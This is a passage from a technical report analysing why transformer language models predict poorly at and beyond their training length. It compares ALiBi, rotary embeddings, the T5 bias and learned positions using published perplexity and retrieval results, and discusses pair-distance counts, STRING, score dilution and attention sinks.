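In non-overlapping evaluation, the ALiBi model with T = 512 improved from 19.73 at its training length to 18.40 at 3,072 tokens, slightly better than the 18.67 of a sinusoidal model trained on 3,072-token sequences. The gain could come from text more than 512 tokens back, which is plausible given the length of the articles, or only from a weaker early token curse.

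Press and colleagues used the S = 1 test to separate these explanations because hardly any of its predictions have short context. If the model benefited from distant text, its S = 1 score should still improve as W grows. The score stayed close to 18, so they attribute the gain to the weaker early token curse. They conclude that ALiBi "might not be using contexts longer than the ones it was trained on".

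A calculation from Press and colleagues' numbers supports their explanation. Suppose ALiBi gains nothing from more distant text, so that its loss stays level after position 512 at the value the S = 1 test gives there. Its non-overlapping perplexity should then be 18.83 at W = 1,024 (measured 18.81), 18.55 at 1,536 (18.50), 18.40 at 2,048 (18.48) and 18.26 at 3,072 (18.40). The weaker early token curse is enough to explain the whole improvement, and at the two longest windows the calculation gives slightly more improvement than was measured.

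That shortfall fits the small rise in the S = 1 scores. Press and colleagues call ALiBi's performance flat, which is fair compared with the alternatives, but with T = 1,024 its S = 1 score worsened from 17.46 to 17.92 between 1,024 and 3,072 tokens. The non-overlapping score improved from 18.66 to 17.96 over the same range, so ALiBi also shows the reversal, though more mildly.

The rise is clearer in their larger models, which have 1.3 billion parameters and trained on 461 gigabytes of text. With T = 512, ALiBi's non-overlapping perplexity was 9.79 at 512 tokens, 9.30 at 1,024 and 9.54 at 2,048. The doubling formula gives an average of about 8.8 for positions 513 to 1,024 and 9.8 for positions 1,025 to 2,048. Reading only the published scores, a tester would see a small deterioration of 0.24 in the last doubling, whereas the newly added positions were about 11% worse than the ones just before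 them. (For the sinusoidal model, the score rose from 9.71 to 37.05 between 512 and 1,024 tokens, which implies a perplexity of about 141 beyond T.)

*Dissecting Transformer Length Extrapolation via the Lens of Receptive Field Analysis* (2022) also rejects non-overlapping scores as a test of extrapolation, the ability to predict well on windows longer than T, because of the early token curse. On a collection of scientific papers, it reports that ALiBi with its standard slopes has a perplexity of 5.57 at 512 tokens, 5.64 at 1,024 and 5.94 at 2,048, so the scores show no gain from the longer inputs.

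*Exploring Transformer Extrapolation* (2023) compares ALiBi, extrapolating from 512 to 9,216 tokens, with sliding-window evaluation on short windows, where the model cannot use distant text. The perplexities were close, as one would expect if ALiBi's distance penalty makes the model ignore most distant text anyway. *When Attention Goes Blind* (2026) describes the penalty as "effectively a sliding window over the attention matrix". In one example, an attention head with a steep slope has an effective window of 124 tokens, which excludes 88.3% of the token pairs in a 2,048-token context.

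ALiBi is still useful on long inputs, because a model that stays stable beyond T gets most of the benefit of a sliding window in a single fast pass. Sliding-window evaluation at W = 512 gives the 512-token model a better perplexity (17.98) than non-overlapping evaluation at W = 3,072 does (18.40), but it is far slower. In *Exploring Transformer Extrapolation*, sliding took 44 times as long on average, for windows of 16 to 512 tokens.

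### The same comparison with rotary embedding

The 2021 paper has no S = 1 scores for rotary embedding (RoPE), now the dominant method in models like Meta's Llama. The closest repeat of the comparison on a rotary model is *Non-record* (2026), an entry in the small-model contest that Paudel and Sheshappanavar studied. It evaluates a model with T = 2,048 at W = 4,096, using NTK scaling, which slows the rotations so the model can accept a longer window. The table gives the scores in bits per byte, measured after the model's weights were compressed. The stride was 64 with the shorter window and 128 with the longer one.

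| | W = 2,048 | W = 4,096 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-overlapping | 1.0968 | 1.0934 | −0.0033 |
| Sliding | 1.0801 | 1.0857 | +0.0056 |

The direction reverses, as it did with the T5 bias. The differences are small and come from one training run, but they are large compared with the variation between runs. The author's final score had a standard deviation of 0.00014 over three runs.

*Non-record* attributes the reversal to the sliding window scoring only positions 3,969 to 4,096, which are far outside the training range. The scores do not establish this, because NTK scaling changes the rotations at every position. If the first 2,048 positions were unaffected, the doubling formula would give an average of 1.0901 for the later ones. That is higher than the 1.0857 at the edge, so the model would have to do worse in the middle of the untrained range than at its end.

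The reversal is real, but it may not be a case of a weak edge, because uniform damage fits the results better. If scaling made every prediction worse by 0.0056 and the curve was otherwise level beyond position 2,048, the non-overlapping score would be about 1.0940, close to the measured 1.0934. The non-overlapping score improved despite the damage because the longer window weakened the early token curse.

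*Non-record* also reports a second model, trained at T = 4,096 so that no position was new at test time. At W = 4,096, its non-overlapping score (1.0944) was better than the first model's at W = 2,048, but its sliding score (1.0845) was worse. *Non-record* suggests that each late position received less training. The contest's ten-minute training limit also left this model with 3,837 training steps instead of 4,393, which could have made it worse at every position. Its sliding score is still 0.0099 below its non-overlapping score, so the model predicts better at the window's edge than it does on average across positions.

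In *Wavelet-based Positional Representation for Long Context*, Oka, Hasegawa and colleagues (2025) reran the 2021 set-up with the same code and hyperparameters. They report scores over whole windows but no S = 1 test. With T = 512, rotary perplexity rose from 19.39 at 512 tokens to 23.25 at 1,012. With T = 1,024, it fell slightly from 18.42 at 1,024 tokens to 18.29 at 1,524, then rose to 33.20 at 3,024.

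Despite the slight improvement, the rotary model of Oka and colleagues probably predicts worse beyond T. The improvement implies an average perplexity of about 18.0 over positions 1,025 to 1,524. In the 2021 models with T = 1,024, the S = 1 score at the training length was 6% to 7% below the non-overlapping one. The same ratio would give the model of Oka and colleagues a perplexity of about 17.2 at position 1,024, which is lower than the 18.0 average beyond it. The size of the effect is uncertain, since the rotary model in the 2021 paper scored 22.59 at 1,524 tokens with nominally the same set-up.

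In larger models, performance beyond T can collapse so severely that the effect is obvious even in an average. *Positional Encoding via Token-Aware Phase Attention* (2025) trained rotary models with 7 billion parameters on 8,000-token sequences and tested them on PG-19 books with a sliding window and a stride of 256. Perplexity rose from 12.21 with a window of 8,000 tokens to 5,878 with a window of 16,000.

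In the same paper, the model was then trained for another 500 steps on sequences of 32,000 tokens. Perplexity fell from 12.97 with a 1,000-token window to 11.79 with a 16,000-token window, but it was 12.96 at 32,000 tokens, the new training length. Because the stride was so short, these scores are close to points on the loss-by-position curve, so the edge was weak even though the model had trained on it. If the loss rises evenly between 16,000 and 32,000 tokens, interpolating between the scores gives a non-overlapping perplexity of about 12.3 for both the 16,000-token and 32,000-token windows, so non-overlapping evaluation would have shown almost no sign of the weak edge.

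The reversal with the T5 bias does not always appear. *Context-aware Biases for Length Extrapolation* (2025) trained models with T = 1,024. On WikiText-103, the data that Press and colleagues used, the T5 model's perplexity rose from 23.60 at 1,024 tokens to 27.64 at 2,048. On educational web pages, with a larger model, it rose from 17.26 to 38.32. If these figures are averages over whole windows, as the set-up suggests, the larger model's perplexity on tokens beyond T was about 85.

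ALiBi held up much better in the same experiment on web pages. Its perplexity was 16.79 at 1,024 tokens, 16.56 at 2,048, 16.67 at 4,096 and 17.23 at 8,192. The doubling formula gives perplexities of about 16.3, 16.8 and 17.8 for the positions added at each step. These estimates rise faster than the published averages, and the positions added in the last step are clearly worse than the average within the training length.

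## Why are long distances poorly learned even within the training length?

A model can perform poorly at the window edge even when the window is no longer than T. One possible reason is that pairs of distant tokens are rare in training, so the model gets little practice using text far behind the current token. In *Why Does the Effective Context Length of LLMs Fall Short?*, An, Zhang and colleagues (2024) count these pairs and argue that their rarity explains why most open models make good use of less than half their training length.

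### Counting the pairs

In a causal model, the token at place k attends to k tokens, including itself, at relative distances from 0 to k − 1. In a full sequence, distance 0 therefore occurs T times, once for each token. Distance 1 occurs T − 1 times, because the first token has no predecessor. In general, distance i occurs

f(i) = T − i

times, and the longest distance, T − 1, occurs only once, between the last token and the first. (An and colleagues call i a "position", but it is a distance between two tokens.)

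A full sequence of 2,048 tokens contains 2,098,176 pairs. Of these, 524,800 (about 25%) are at distances of 1,024 or more, and 131,328 (about 6%) are at distances of 1,536 or more. For any sequence length T, roughly a quarter of the pairs are at distances of at least T/2, and roughly a sixteenth are at distances of at least 3T/4.

Long distances are rare in training, but they are most common in predictions at the end of the window. At position 2,048, a quarter of the visible tokens are at least 1,536 tokens away. In a sliding-window evaluation with W = T and a stride of 1, the share of these distances is therefore about four times as large as in training.

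### Short documents, packing and masks

Many documents are shorter than the training length. If tokens attend only within their own document, a document of |s| tokens contributes to the count for distance i only if it is longer than i. An and colleagues add up the contributions of all training sequences:

f(i) = Σ max(|s| − i, 0)

Four documents of 512 tokens have as many tokens as one of 2,048, but only a quarter as many token pairs, and none of those pairs are 512 or more tokens apart.

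An and colleagues applied the formula to SlimPajama, a collection of 627 billion tokens of web pages, books, code and other text, with T = 2,048. About a fifth of the sequences had 256 to 512 tokens. Another fifth had about 2,048, because the usual training code cuts longer documents into pieces of that length. Distances of 1,024 or more made up less than 20% of all pairs, and distances of 1,536 or more less than 5%. Even if every sequence were full, these shares would rise only to 25% and 6%, so most of the imbalance comes from causal attention itself.

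Developers usually pack documents, joining them into sequences of exactly T tokens with a special token at each boundary. Under an ordinary causal mask, tokens can attend across these boundaries, so every sequence counts as full and f(i) is again T − i. An intra-document mask blocks attention between documents and restores the lower count. *SkyLadder* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports that with such a mask, fewer than 1% of contexts in the training data it examined reached the full 8,192 tokens. According to *The Announcement Carries the Cue* (2026), DeepSeek-V3 was trained without the mask, while Olmo 3 was trained with it on sequences of 65,536 tokens but not on those of 8,192.

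Packing without a mask adds many long-distance pairs, but most of the added pairs join unrelated texts. *Analysing The Impact of Sequence Composition on Language Model Pre-Training* (Zhao, Qu and colleagues, 2024) compares models of 1.3 billion parameters trained with and without the mask on 150 billion tokens of SlimPajama. With T = 8,192, the mask lowered average perplexity from 9.07 to 8.08 on test documents scored separately. Even on books, perplexity fell from 11.34 to 10.70. The masked models did better with fewer long-distance pairs, so the number of pairs overstates how much a model can learn from them.

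Some developers also restart the position numbers at each document. In exact arithmetic this does not affect rotary embedding (RoPE), which depends only on distance. But Wang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *When Precision Meets Position*, found that restarting improved long-context scores in models trained with BFloat16, a 16-bit number format whose rounding errors disturb the rotations. The drawback, they point out, is that training then covers the full range of rotation angles only in documents that fill the window.

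### Rare distances and rare positions

Late positions can get plenty of training even when long distances are rare. In full sequences, the model makes one prediction at every position, so it trains as often at position 2,048 as at position 1. If documents are short and the model processes them separately or with a mask between them, late positions are rare too. The table compares three cases with T = 2,048.

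| Length of documents | Predictions beyond position 1,536 | Pairs at distance 1,536 or more |
|---|---|---|
| All 2,048 tokens | 25% | 6.3% |
| Spread evenly from 1 to 2,048 | 6.3% | 1.6% |
| All 512 tokens | 0% | 0% |

The number of token pairs at distance i equals the number of predictions made from positions beyond i, because each token beyond position i attends to exactly one token at distance i and earlier tokens attend to none. In full sequences, this number falls as i grows only because fewer positions remain before the end of the window.

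If late positions are rare in training, the loss near the end of the training length can easily be high, because errors there hardly affect the total training loss. The effect is clearest with learned position encodings, since training updates each row of the position table only when a sequence reaches that position. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (Mohsin, Umer and colleagues, 2025) notes that the last rows often stay close to their initial values if most sequences are short.

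Rare distances alone are a weaker reason to expect a high loss. In full sequences, the last position counts as much towards the training loss as any other. If attention to distant tokens made its predictions worse, training would tend to reduce that attention. The likely result is a model that mostly ignores distant text and whose loss levels off near T instead of rising. Hu and colleagues measured only small gains from distant text, so ignoring it raises the average loss only slightly. The loss of Lin and colleagues' transformers did not rise at the edge.

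Mohsin and colleagues offer a proof that rare pairs remain undertrained. They bound the expected training update from a pair by a constant times the pair's probability, and conclude that attention between tokens in rare pairs stays close to its initial value. However, they leave out the updates from all other pairs, which can also change this attention because a rotary model uses the same query and key matrices at every distance. They also confuse late positions with long distances. They assume that tokens near the end of the window are rare and conclude that attention to distant tokens is weak, but for a prediction at the edge of the window, the tokens near the end are the closest ones.

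### The probing experiment

To test their explanation, An and colleagues trained two models of 1.3 billion parameters on SlimPajama for 1 trillion tokens each, one with T = 2,048 and the other with T = 4,096. After every 10 billion tokens, they measured the longest text each model could search successfully. They hid four six-digit numbers, or "needles", in a collection of essays and asked for them at the end. The model had to retrieve at least two. They lengthened the text in steps of 128 tokens, ran 500 tests at each length, and took the length at which the model began to fail as the limit of its effective length.

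Both models reached an effective length of 1,024 after about 300 billion tokens. The model with the longer training length reached about 1,400 by 400 billion tokens, whereas the other needed about 1 trillion.

The distance count explains this difference fairly well. If every sequence fills the training length T, N training tokens contain N × (1 − i/T) pairs at distance i. At distance 1,400, that is about 263 billion pairs after 400 billion tokens at T = 4,096, and about 316 billion after 1 trillion tokens at T = 2,048. Using the actual document lengths, An and colleagues found a closer match. Both models reached an effective length of 1,280 when they had seen that distance about 100 billion times.

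But f(1,280) is also the number of predictions the model has made with more than 1,280 tokens in view, so the experiment can't show whether a model needs practice with a particular distance or with long contexts in general. It also used one training run for each of two lengths, and An and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test training lengths above 4,096.

The positions where retrieval failed are consistent with distance being the problem. The model with T = 2,048 had trouble with needles more than 1,536 tokens before the question, and Llama 3.1 8B, with a training length of 128,000 tokens, had trouble beyond about 90,000 tokens. In all 13 open models tested, most failures occurred when the needle was in the first third of the text, furthest from the question.

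### STRING: replacing long distances with shorter ones

If the model handles long distances badly because it rarely saw them, it might do better if distant tokens appeared closer. An and colleagues tried this with a method called STRING, which changes the distances that rotary embedding uses at test time and leaves the model's weights alone. They illustrate it with nine tokens. The last token's distances to the nine tokens, from first to last, are

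8, 7, 6, 5, 4, 3, 2, 1, 0

STRING first drops the rare distances, here those of 6 or more, which leaves three gaps at the start:

–, –, –, 5, 4, 3, 2, 1, 0

It then fills the gaps by moving the remaining distances three places to the left. The last three tokens keep their original distances:

5, 4, 3, 2, 1, 0, 2, 1, 0

Now the sixth token has distance 0, as if it were the current token. To keep the nearest tokens distinct, STRING adds a small number W′ to every shifted distance. With W′ = 1, the row becomes

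6, 5, 4, 3, 2, 1, 2, 1, 0

With a shift of S′ tokens, any distance i of S′ or more becomes i − S′ + W′. An and colleagues set S′ to a third of the training length and W′ to 128. (They write S and W, but this report uses those letters for the stride and the evaluation window.) Some near and far tokens then have the same distance, so the position encoding alone can't always distinguish them.

The table shows the percentage of four-needle tests passed by seven models, each tested at its own training length.

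| Model | T | Original | With STRING |
|---|---|---|---|
| TinyLlama-1.3B (An and colleagues' own) | 2K | 56.6 | 84.6 |
| TinyLlama-1.1B | 2K | 69.8 | 97.2 |
| Llama-2-7B | 4K | 98.0 | 100.0 |
| Llama-3-8B | 8K | 99.8 | 99.6 |
| LWM-7B | 32K | 31.8 | 50.4 |
| Mistral-7B | 32K | 52.8 | 73.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 128K | 66.0 | 95.2 |
| Average | | 67.8 | 85.7 |

Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B had almost no room to improve. Long distances make up a small share of pairs for any causal model, so that alone does not prevent retrieval. The absolute number of examples may matter more, as the probing experiment also suggests.

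STRING also helped on broader tests. On RULER, a set of 13 synthetic tasks, STRING raised the average score at 128,000 tokens from 66.6 to 81.7 for Llama 3.1 70B and from 53.7 to 84.6 for Qwen2 72B. Llama 3.1 8B improved only from 77.0 to 80.0. On InfiniteBench, which includes summarising and answering questions about long texts, Llama 3.1 70B improved from 45.3 to 56.9. About 70% of that gain came from a single task, looking up values by their keys, where the score rose from 2 to 76.

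An and colleagues also tried three other methods that reassign distances, ReRoPE, Self-Extend and DCA, and set them to treat only the first two-thirds of the training length as usable. All three slightly lowered Llama 3.1 8B's score on RULER, to between 74.4 and 76.8. Avoiding the rarest distances is therefore not enough to improve the score, and how a method replaces them also matters.

### Better retrieval and lower loss

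The STRING results come from tasks in which the answer depends on a few distant tokens. Predictions in ordinary text rarely depend on such tokens, so retrieval could improve greatly with almost no change in loss at the edge. The loss could even rise if the altered distances disturb ordinary predictions.

Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *LaMPE*, start from the same premise as An and colleagues. When they reran STRING on the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, the model's average score on seven InfiniteBench tasks rose from 54.8 to 60.7, which confirms the gain on retrieval-heavy tests. Their own method compresses distances by an amount that depends on the input's length, and they measured its effect on perplexity with passages from PG-19 books.

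| Model | T | Window | Original perplexity | With LaMPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 4K | 4K | 7.13 | 7.29 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 8K | 4K | 8.81 | 8.41 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 8K | 8K | 8.14 | 7.70 |

With the window at the full training length, perplexity improved for Llama 3 but worsened for Llama 2. Even the Llama 3 result is weak evidence that rare distances were the problem. Its loss fell by 0.056 with an 8K window and by 0.046 with a 4K window. The 4K window contains none of the distances in the upper half of the model's range, so most of the benefit must have another cause. The results also give only one perplexity per window length, so they do not show how much of the change occurred at the last positions.

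Zhang and colleagues offer one more hint that models learn distances near T poorly. They capped the compressed distances at three-quarters of T because perplexity rose substantially beyond that point. But elsewhere in the paper they report that, for long inputs, perplexity kept falling as they extended the range to T.

### Rival explanations

A late position also has more tokens competing for attention. Bansal, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Let's (not) just put things in Context*, call the result score dilution. If m irrelevant tokens have attention scores no more than Δ below that of the relevant token, the relevant token's weight is at most

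1 / (1 + m · e^(−Δ))

Suppose all the irrelevant tokens have the same attention score. For the relevant token to get half of the attention, its score must be 6.9 higher than theirs in a context of 1,024 tokens and 7.6 higher in a context of 2,048. The required difference grows with context length, no matter how often the model saw each distance in training.

Bansal and colleagues measured dilution in Qwen3-4B by asking it to find an error in a log of bank transactions. As the log grew from 512 to 9,560 tokens, the attention weight on the relevant tokens fell from 0.46 to 0.04, and accuracy fell from 36% to 1%. Both fell similarly with the rotary embedding switched off. They conclude that dilution, rather than scarce training data alone, is the main cause of failure in these tasks. The evidence is suggestive, but a model that handles long distances badly would also give the relevant tokens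 less weight, and switching off the embedding itself harms a model trained with it. Dilution alone also does not explain STRING's gains, since STRING leaves the number of competing tokens unchanged.

The cause may instead be rotary embedding itself. Wu, Du and Peng (2026), in *RoPE at the End of Its Rope?*, analyse a trade-off between its fast and slow rotations. The fast ones make attention scores fluctuate with distance, so an irrelevant token can outscore a relevant one. The slow ones are stable but barely distinguish neighbouring positions. Wu and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, a given comparison between two tokens must suffer from at least one of these faults beyond some context length. Rescaling the fast rotations without retraining raised accuracy by up to 25 percentage points on Llama 3.1 8B. STRING's success fits this account and An and colleagues' equally well,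 because shortening distances would help whether long ones were rare in training or inherently hard to use.

Training on long sequences can also harm a model's predictions at early positions. In *SkyLadder*, Zhu and colleagues found that models with a shorter training length did better on standard benchmarks for the same number of training tokens. This held even without any position encoding, so more practice with nearby rotary distances can't be the reason. In *Context Scaling is No Free Lunch*, Uzunoglu, Van Durme and Khashabi (2026) trained only on books of at least 65,536 tokens, so that long documents weren't scarce. Loss on ordinary test texts still got worse once the training length passed about 8,192 tokens. These tests used short contexts, so they provide no evidence about the edge of the training length.

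Distance alone does not easily explain some newer retrieval results. *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not* (2026) reports 96% to 99% accuracy at 32,000 tokens when neutral filler separated the relevant passage from the question. When a mask hid the filler but the distances stayed the same, accuracy dropped to between 48% and 54%. Dilution does not explain the drop either, because hiding the filler removed competing tokens. The paper's explanation is that the mask creates long gaps between visible tokens, and such gaps never occur in training.

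*Positional Failures in Long-Context LLMs* (2026) tested reasoning instead of retrieval. With 64,000 tokens of input, the model MiMo-v2-Flash solved 96% of tasks placed at the end but only 8% of those placed in the middle. Repeating the task at the end raised accuracy to match that of tasks placed at the end when the input was 8,000 tokens long, but not when it was 64,000, even though the model then had a copy of the task near the end.

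## Why does prediction fail beyond the training length?

Long distances between tokens are rare in training, and distances equal to or greater than the training length T never occur. A model with T = 2,048 has never made a prediction from position 2,049 or compared two tokens 2,048 places apart. Its behavior beyond the training length depends first on how it represents order. But models also fail when their position encoding introduces nothing new, so a full explanation has to include the number of tokens competing for attention and how the model was trained.

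### Absolute positions without training

A developer can easily make the table of a learned position encoding longer than the training sequences. Singh, Mishra and Raut (2026), in *Relative Positions Generalize, Absolute Positions Memorize*, prove that the extra rows learn nothing. No training sequence reaches a position beyond T, so the gradient for its row is exactly zero at every step. The only thing that can still change such a row, p_j for position j, is weight decay, a common technique that shrinks all weights slightly at each step:

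p_j ← (1 − ηλ) · p_j

Here η is the learning rate and λ is the strength of the weight decay. The row keeps its random initial values if there is no weight decay, and otherwise shrinks towards zero. It contains no information about the task in either case.

Singh and colleagues tested this on a model with one layer and one attention head. The model read random tokens from a vocabulary of 20 and had to copy the token a fixed number of places (the offset) before the last one. It trained on sequences of 8 to 16 tokens. With a learned encoding and an offset of one, accuracy was 100% within the training range and about 7% on longer sequences, compared with 5% for random guessing. The table shows the effect of weight decay with an offset of two.

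| Weight decay λ | Length of trained rows | Length of untrained rows | Accuracy beyond T |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8.18 | 8.08 | 8% |
| 0.0001 | 3.83 | 0.20 | 10% |
| 0.01 | 0.66 | 0.20 | 9% |

(The formula alone would shrink the untrained rows by only about 4% in the 4,000 training steps, even with the stronger decay. They probably shrank so much more because the experiments used Adam, an optimiser that rescales updates, so that even a tiny decay term can produce a full-sized step.)

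The model failed equally badly whether the new rows were random vectors of normal length or almost zero. Stretching the trained part of the table over the longer sequence did not help, and neither did reusing its last row.

Singh and colleagues explain the failure by implicit bias, the tendency of training to settle on one of the many solutions that fit the training data. With a learned position encoding, the model learns relations between the encodings of particular positions. On longer sequences, its attention stayed fixed on a position inside the trained range. With weight decay, this was usually position 12 or 13 (counting from zero), close to where the answer is in the longest training sequence. With rotary embedding (RoPE), a rule such as "attend two positions back" works the same at every length. The RoPE model chose the correct distance in every run at every length tested, up to 48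 tokens.

A relative encoding is not sufficient for a model to predict well beyond its training length. When Singh and colleagues removed the softmax and used the raw scores as weights, the RoPE model reached 96% accuracy within the training range but 7% at 48 tokens, where the softmax version reached 100%. The raw-score model had found a solution that fitted the trained distances but behaved arbitrarily at all others. In the softmax model, the keys shared a large component. The queries had a matching component, rotated by the angle for the required distance, so the average score was highest at that distance.

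A larger version of the experiment, with two layers and four heads, required a prediction at every position. Accuracy with the learned encoding was 66% at 24 tokens, 51% at 32 and 37% at 48. These figures are close to 16/24, 16/32 and 16/48, the shares of positions inside the training range. The model was accurate at those positions and was guessing at the rest. Averaging over the whole sequence hid this complete failure beyond the training range, because the average fell only gradually as sequences got longer.

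Sinusoidal encoding uses a formula to compute the vector for every position, so it has no untrained rows. But the rest of the network has never processed the vectors for positions beyond T. Press and colleagues' 1.3-billion-parameter sinusoidal models got worse when the input was just one token longer than the training length.

### Rotary angles outside the trained range

A window longer than the training length contains distances between tokens that were absent from training. According to *Periodic and Harmonic Periodic RoPE for Length Extrapolation in LLMs* (2026), models generalise reliably only to distances that occurred in training. A high position number is not a problem in itself, because RoPE depends only on the distance between tokens.

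With the usual base of 10,000 and a head dimension of 128, RoPE has 64 pairs of numbers, and pair r needs

2π · 10000^(r/64)

tokens of distance to make a full turn. This exceeds 2,048 when r is greater than 40.2. The pairs run from 0 to 63, so 23 of the 64, from pair 41 onwards, never complete a turn when T is 2,048.

| Pair | Tokens per turn | Rotation at distance 2,048 | Rotation at distance 4,096 |
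|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.3 | 326 turns | 652 turns |
| 40 | 1,987 | 1.03 turns | 2.06 turns |
| 41 | 2,294 | 0.89 turns | 1.79 turns |
| 52 | 11,173 | 66° | 132° |
| 63 | 54,410 | 14° | 27° |

With T = 4,096, the same calculation gives 18 pairs, or 36 dimensions. *Scaling Laws of RoPE-based Extrapolation* (2023) describes the same number of dimensions as lacking sufficient training. *Resonance RoPE* (2024) makes the same distinction between pairs that take new values on longer inputs and pairs that do not.

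When the window grows from 2,048 to 4,096 tokens, all 23 slow pairs reach new angles. Pairs 41 to 45 complete their first turn, and the other 18 rotate further but still don't complete one. During training, the slowest pair's angle never exceeds 14° and its cosine stays between 0.97 and 1, so the model can treat the pair as almost unaffected by distance. At a distance of 8,192 tokens, the angle is 54° and the cosine is 0.59.

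New angles do not always cause errors. In Singh and colleagues' one-layer experiment, 28 of RoPE's 32 pairs could not complete a turn within 16 tokens, but the model was still perfect at 48 tokens with an offset of two. It only had to find a nearby token, and the new, longer distances never scored higher than the correct one. An explanation of why language models fail therefore has to show how the new angles affect attention.

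Wertheimer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) offer one explanation in *Frayed RoPE and Long Inputs*. Softmax weights add up to one, so an attention head with nothing useful to retrieve must still put its attention somewhere. Most heads put it on the first token, the "attention sink". In the models they studied, keys and queries form two tight clusters on roughly opposite sides of the origin, which makes their dot products negative on average. The first token has an unusually short key, so its dot product with any query is close to zero. That is higher than the typical score, so the first token gets the most attention unless another token scores higher.

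RoPE rotates the keys and queries, and over long inputs the slowly rotating pairs of dimensions turn far enough for the key and query clusters to spread and overlap. Ordinary tokens then start to get positive scores by accident and draw attention away from the sink. In Llama 3 8B, which has a training length of about 8,000 tokens, the share of attention on the first token was stable up to that length, then fell sharply toward zero. The share stayed roughly constant when Wertheimer and colleagues computed attention without the rotations.

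They also trained models with 1 billion parameters at T = 4,000 and tested them on RULER, a set of synthetic long-text tasks. Ordinary RoPE scored 39.7 at the training length and 0.01 at twice that length. In another model, they sped up the slow pairs so that every pair completed a turn during training. This model scored 16.0 at 4,000 tokens, 7.6 at 8,000 and 2.4 at 16,000. Removing the unseen angles therefore prevented the sudden collapse but greatly lowered accuracy within the training length. Scores still fell as length increased, which suggests a second cause.

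### The T5 bias and ALiBi

The T5 bias uses the same learned number for all distances beyond 128, so all its learned numbers are well trained if T is at least several hundred. A token 3,000 places back receives the same bias as one 200 places back, so a longer window adds no untrained values to the attention score.

However, the T5 bias does not limit the combined influence of distant tokens. A prediction at position 512 has 384 visible tokens at distances of 128 or more, all with the same bias. At position 3,072, it has 2,944 such tokens. In the copying task of Singh and colleagues, a model with a T5-style bias found the right token at every offset, but its accuracy fell from 100% to 44% as the sequences grew longer.

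ALiBi's penalty, by contrast, keeps growing with distance. If all tokens had the same score before the penalty, the share of attention on tokens at distance D or more would be at most about e^(−aD), where a is the head's slope. Even with the smallest standard slope, 1/256, this limit is 14% for a distance of 512, 2% for 1,024 and 0.03% for 2,048. Adding more distant tokens therefore hardly changes the attention weights, which explains why ALiBi's loss stays nearly level beyond T and why the model gains so little from the added text.

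The penalty also limits what a head can select. In the copying task, ALiBi reached about 97% when the answer was one place back but only 11% to 13% when it was two places back, because it always favours the nearer token. A model with more heads and layers can overcome this limit. RoPE has no such built-in preference, as Li points out.

### Attention spread over more tokens

The score dilution that Bansal and colleagues describe makes retrieval harder within the training length, and it continues beyond that length. By their formula, if a relevant key scores 8 higher than all the others, and the others score equally, its weight is 0.85 among 512 keys, 0.42 among 4,096 and 0.08 among 32,768. Keeping a weight of 0.85 among 4,096 keys would take a score difference of about 10.1. Training on 512 tokens does not require a model to learn so large a difference.

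*Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention* (2025) shows that if attention scores stay within a fixed range, the entropy of the softmax weights must approach log n, the value for perfectly even attention, as the number of tokens n grows. Entmax, an alternative to softmax that can give low-scoring tokens a weight of exactly zero, can keep the same weights at any length.

The small RoPE model of Singh and colleagues provides a measured example. With an offset of two, the attention weight on the correct token was approximately

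1 / (1.06 + 0.0067 · (n − 1))

where n is the length of the sequence. Between 16 and 48 tokens, the measured peak of attention fell from 0.83 to 0.69, but accuracy remained at 100%. With an offset of one, the weight fell faster, and accuracy dropped to 83% at 48 tokens. Dilution can therefore go on for some time before it causes errors.

Models without a position encoding are a useful test because they have neither untrained rows nor unseen angles. *The Impact of Positional Encoding on Length Generalization in Transformers* (2023) found that, on a set of reasoning-like tasks, these models generalised to longer inputs better than models with any of the usual encodings. But they also fail eventually. In *Length Generalization of Causal Transformers without Position Encoding* (2024), a model with T = 2,000 kept its perplexity up to about 2,400 tokens and then collapsed. The collapse always coincided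 with attention heads spreading their weight evenly over the tokens. That alone would not show which caused which, but sharpening the attention by adjusting a single number improved results considerably.

The most common remedy is to multiply the scores by a factor that grows with log n. In the example above, going from 512 to 4,096 keys would multiply the difference by log 4,096 / log 512, or 4/3, raising it from 8 to 10.7. The relevant key's weight would then be 0.91 instead of 0.42. *Overcoming a Theoretical Limitation of Self-Attention* (2022) tried this in machine translation. The scaling helped significantly when the model trained on sentences of up to 20 tokens and translated longer ones, but made no significant difference when training and test sentences had similar lengths.

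*Scalable-Softmax Is Superior for Attention* (2025) adds a learned multiplier to the log n factor. Models trained with it from the start generalised best, but adding it to an already trained model also helped somewhat. *TabICLv2* (2026), which presents a model for tabular data, cites a theoretical result that scaling by log n is necessary to keep attention sharp, and describes newer versions that calculate the factor partly from the input. *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?* (2026) attributes failures in searching through a million tokens of documents to the same spreading of attention.

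Wertheimer and colleagues' experiments help separate the effect of dilution from that of unseen angles. Their encoding, RoPE-ID, rotates only half of each head's dimensions, and every rotated dimension makes at least two full turns within the training length. Longer windows therefore introduce no new angles, yet the 1-billion-parameter model's RULER score still fell from 39.2 at 4,000 tokens to 14.3 at 16,000. With length-dependent scaling of the attention scores, it fell only to 30.8. For a 3-billion-parameter model, this scaling raised the score at 16,000 tokens from 22.0 to 42.0, close to its score of 44.9 at the training length.

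### Overfitting to the training length

*Length Generalization Needs Proper Regularization* (Vasylenko, Lindemann and colleagues, 2026) found that a model's ability to handle longer texts rises and then falls during training. The mechanisms so far don't easily explain this, because they are all properties of the architecture and should affect a model in much the same way however long it trains. The study trained transformers with 400 million parameters on 40 billion tokens, with T = 2,000. The models used NAPE, which combines ALiBi with attention that has no position encoding, rather than RoPE or learned positions.

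Vasylenko and colleagues measured loss by position on 2,000 long scientific papers, and retrieval on RULER at two to four times the training length. With weight decay, both were best after about 12,000 to 28,000 steps, or roughly 6 to 15 billion tokens, after which loss beyond the training length rose and retrieval got worse. Without weight decay, the best point came at 44,000 steps. Loss beyond the training length was lower and flatter than with weight decay, and the best RULER score was 55% higher, but by the end of training that score had fallen to little more than half its peak.

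These curves show the best of three runs in each setting, but averages over all three support the same conclusion. At the end of training, the models with weight decay failed on retrieval almost as soon as the text exceeded the training length. Their average RULER score fell from 40.4 at 2,000 tokens to 3.1 at 4,000.

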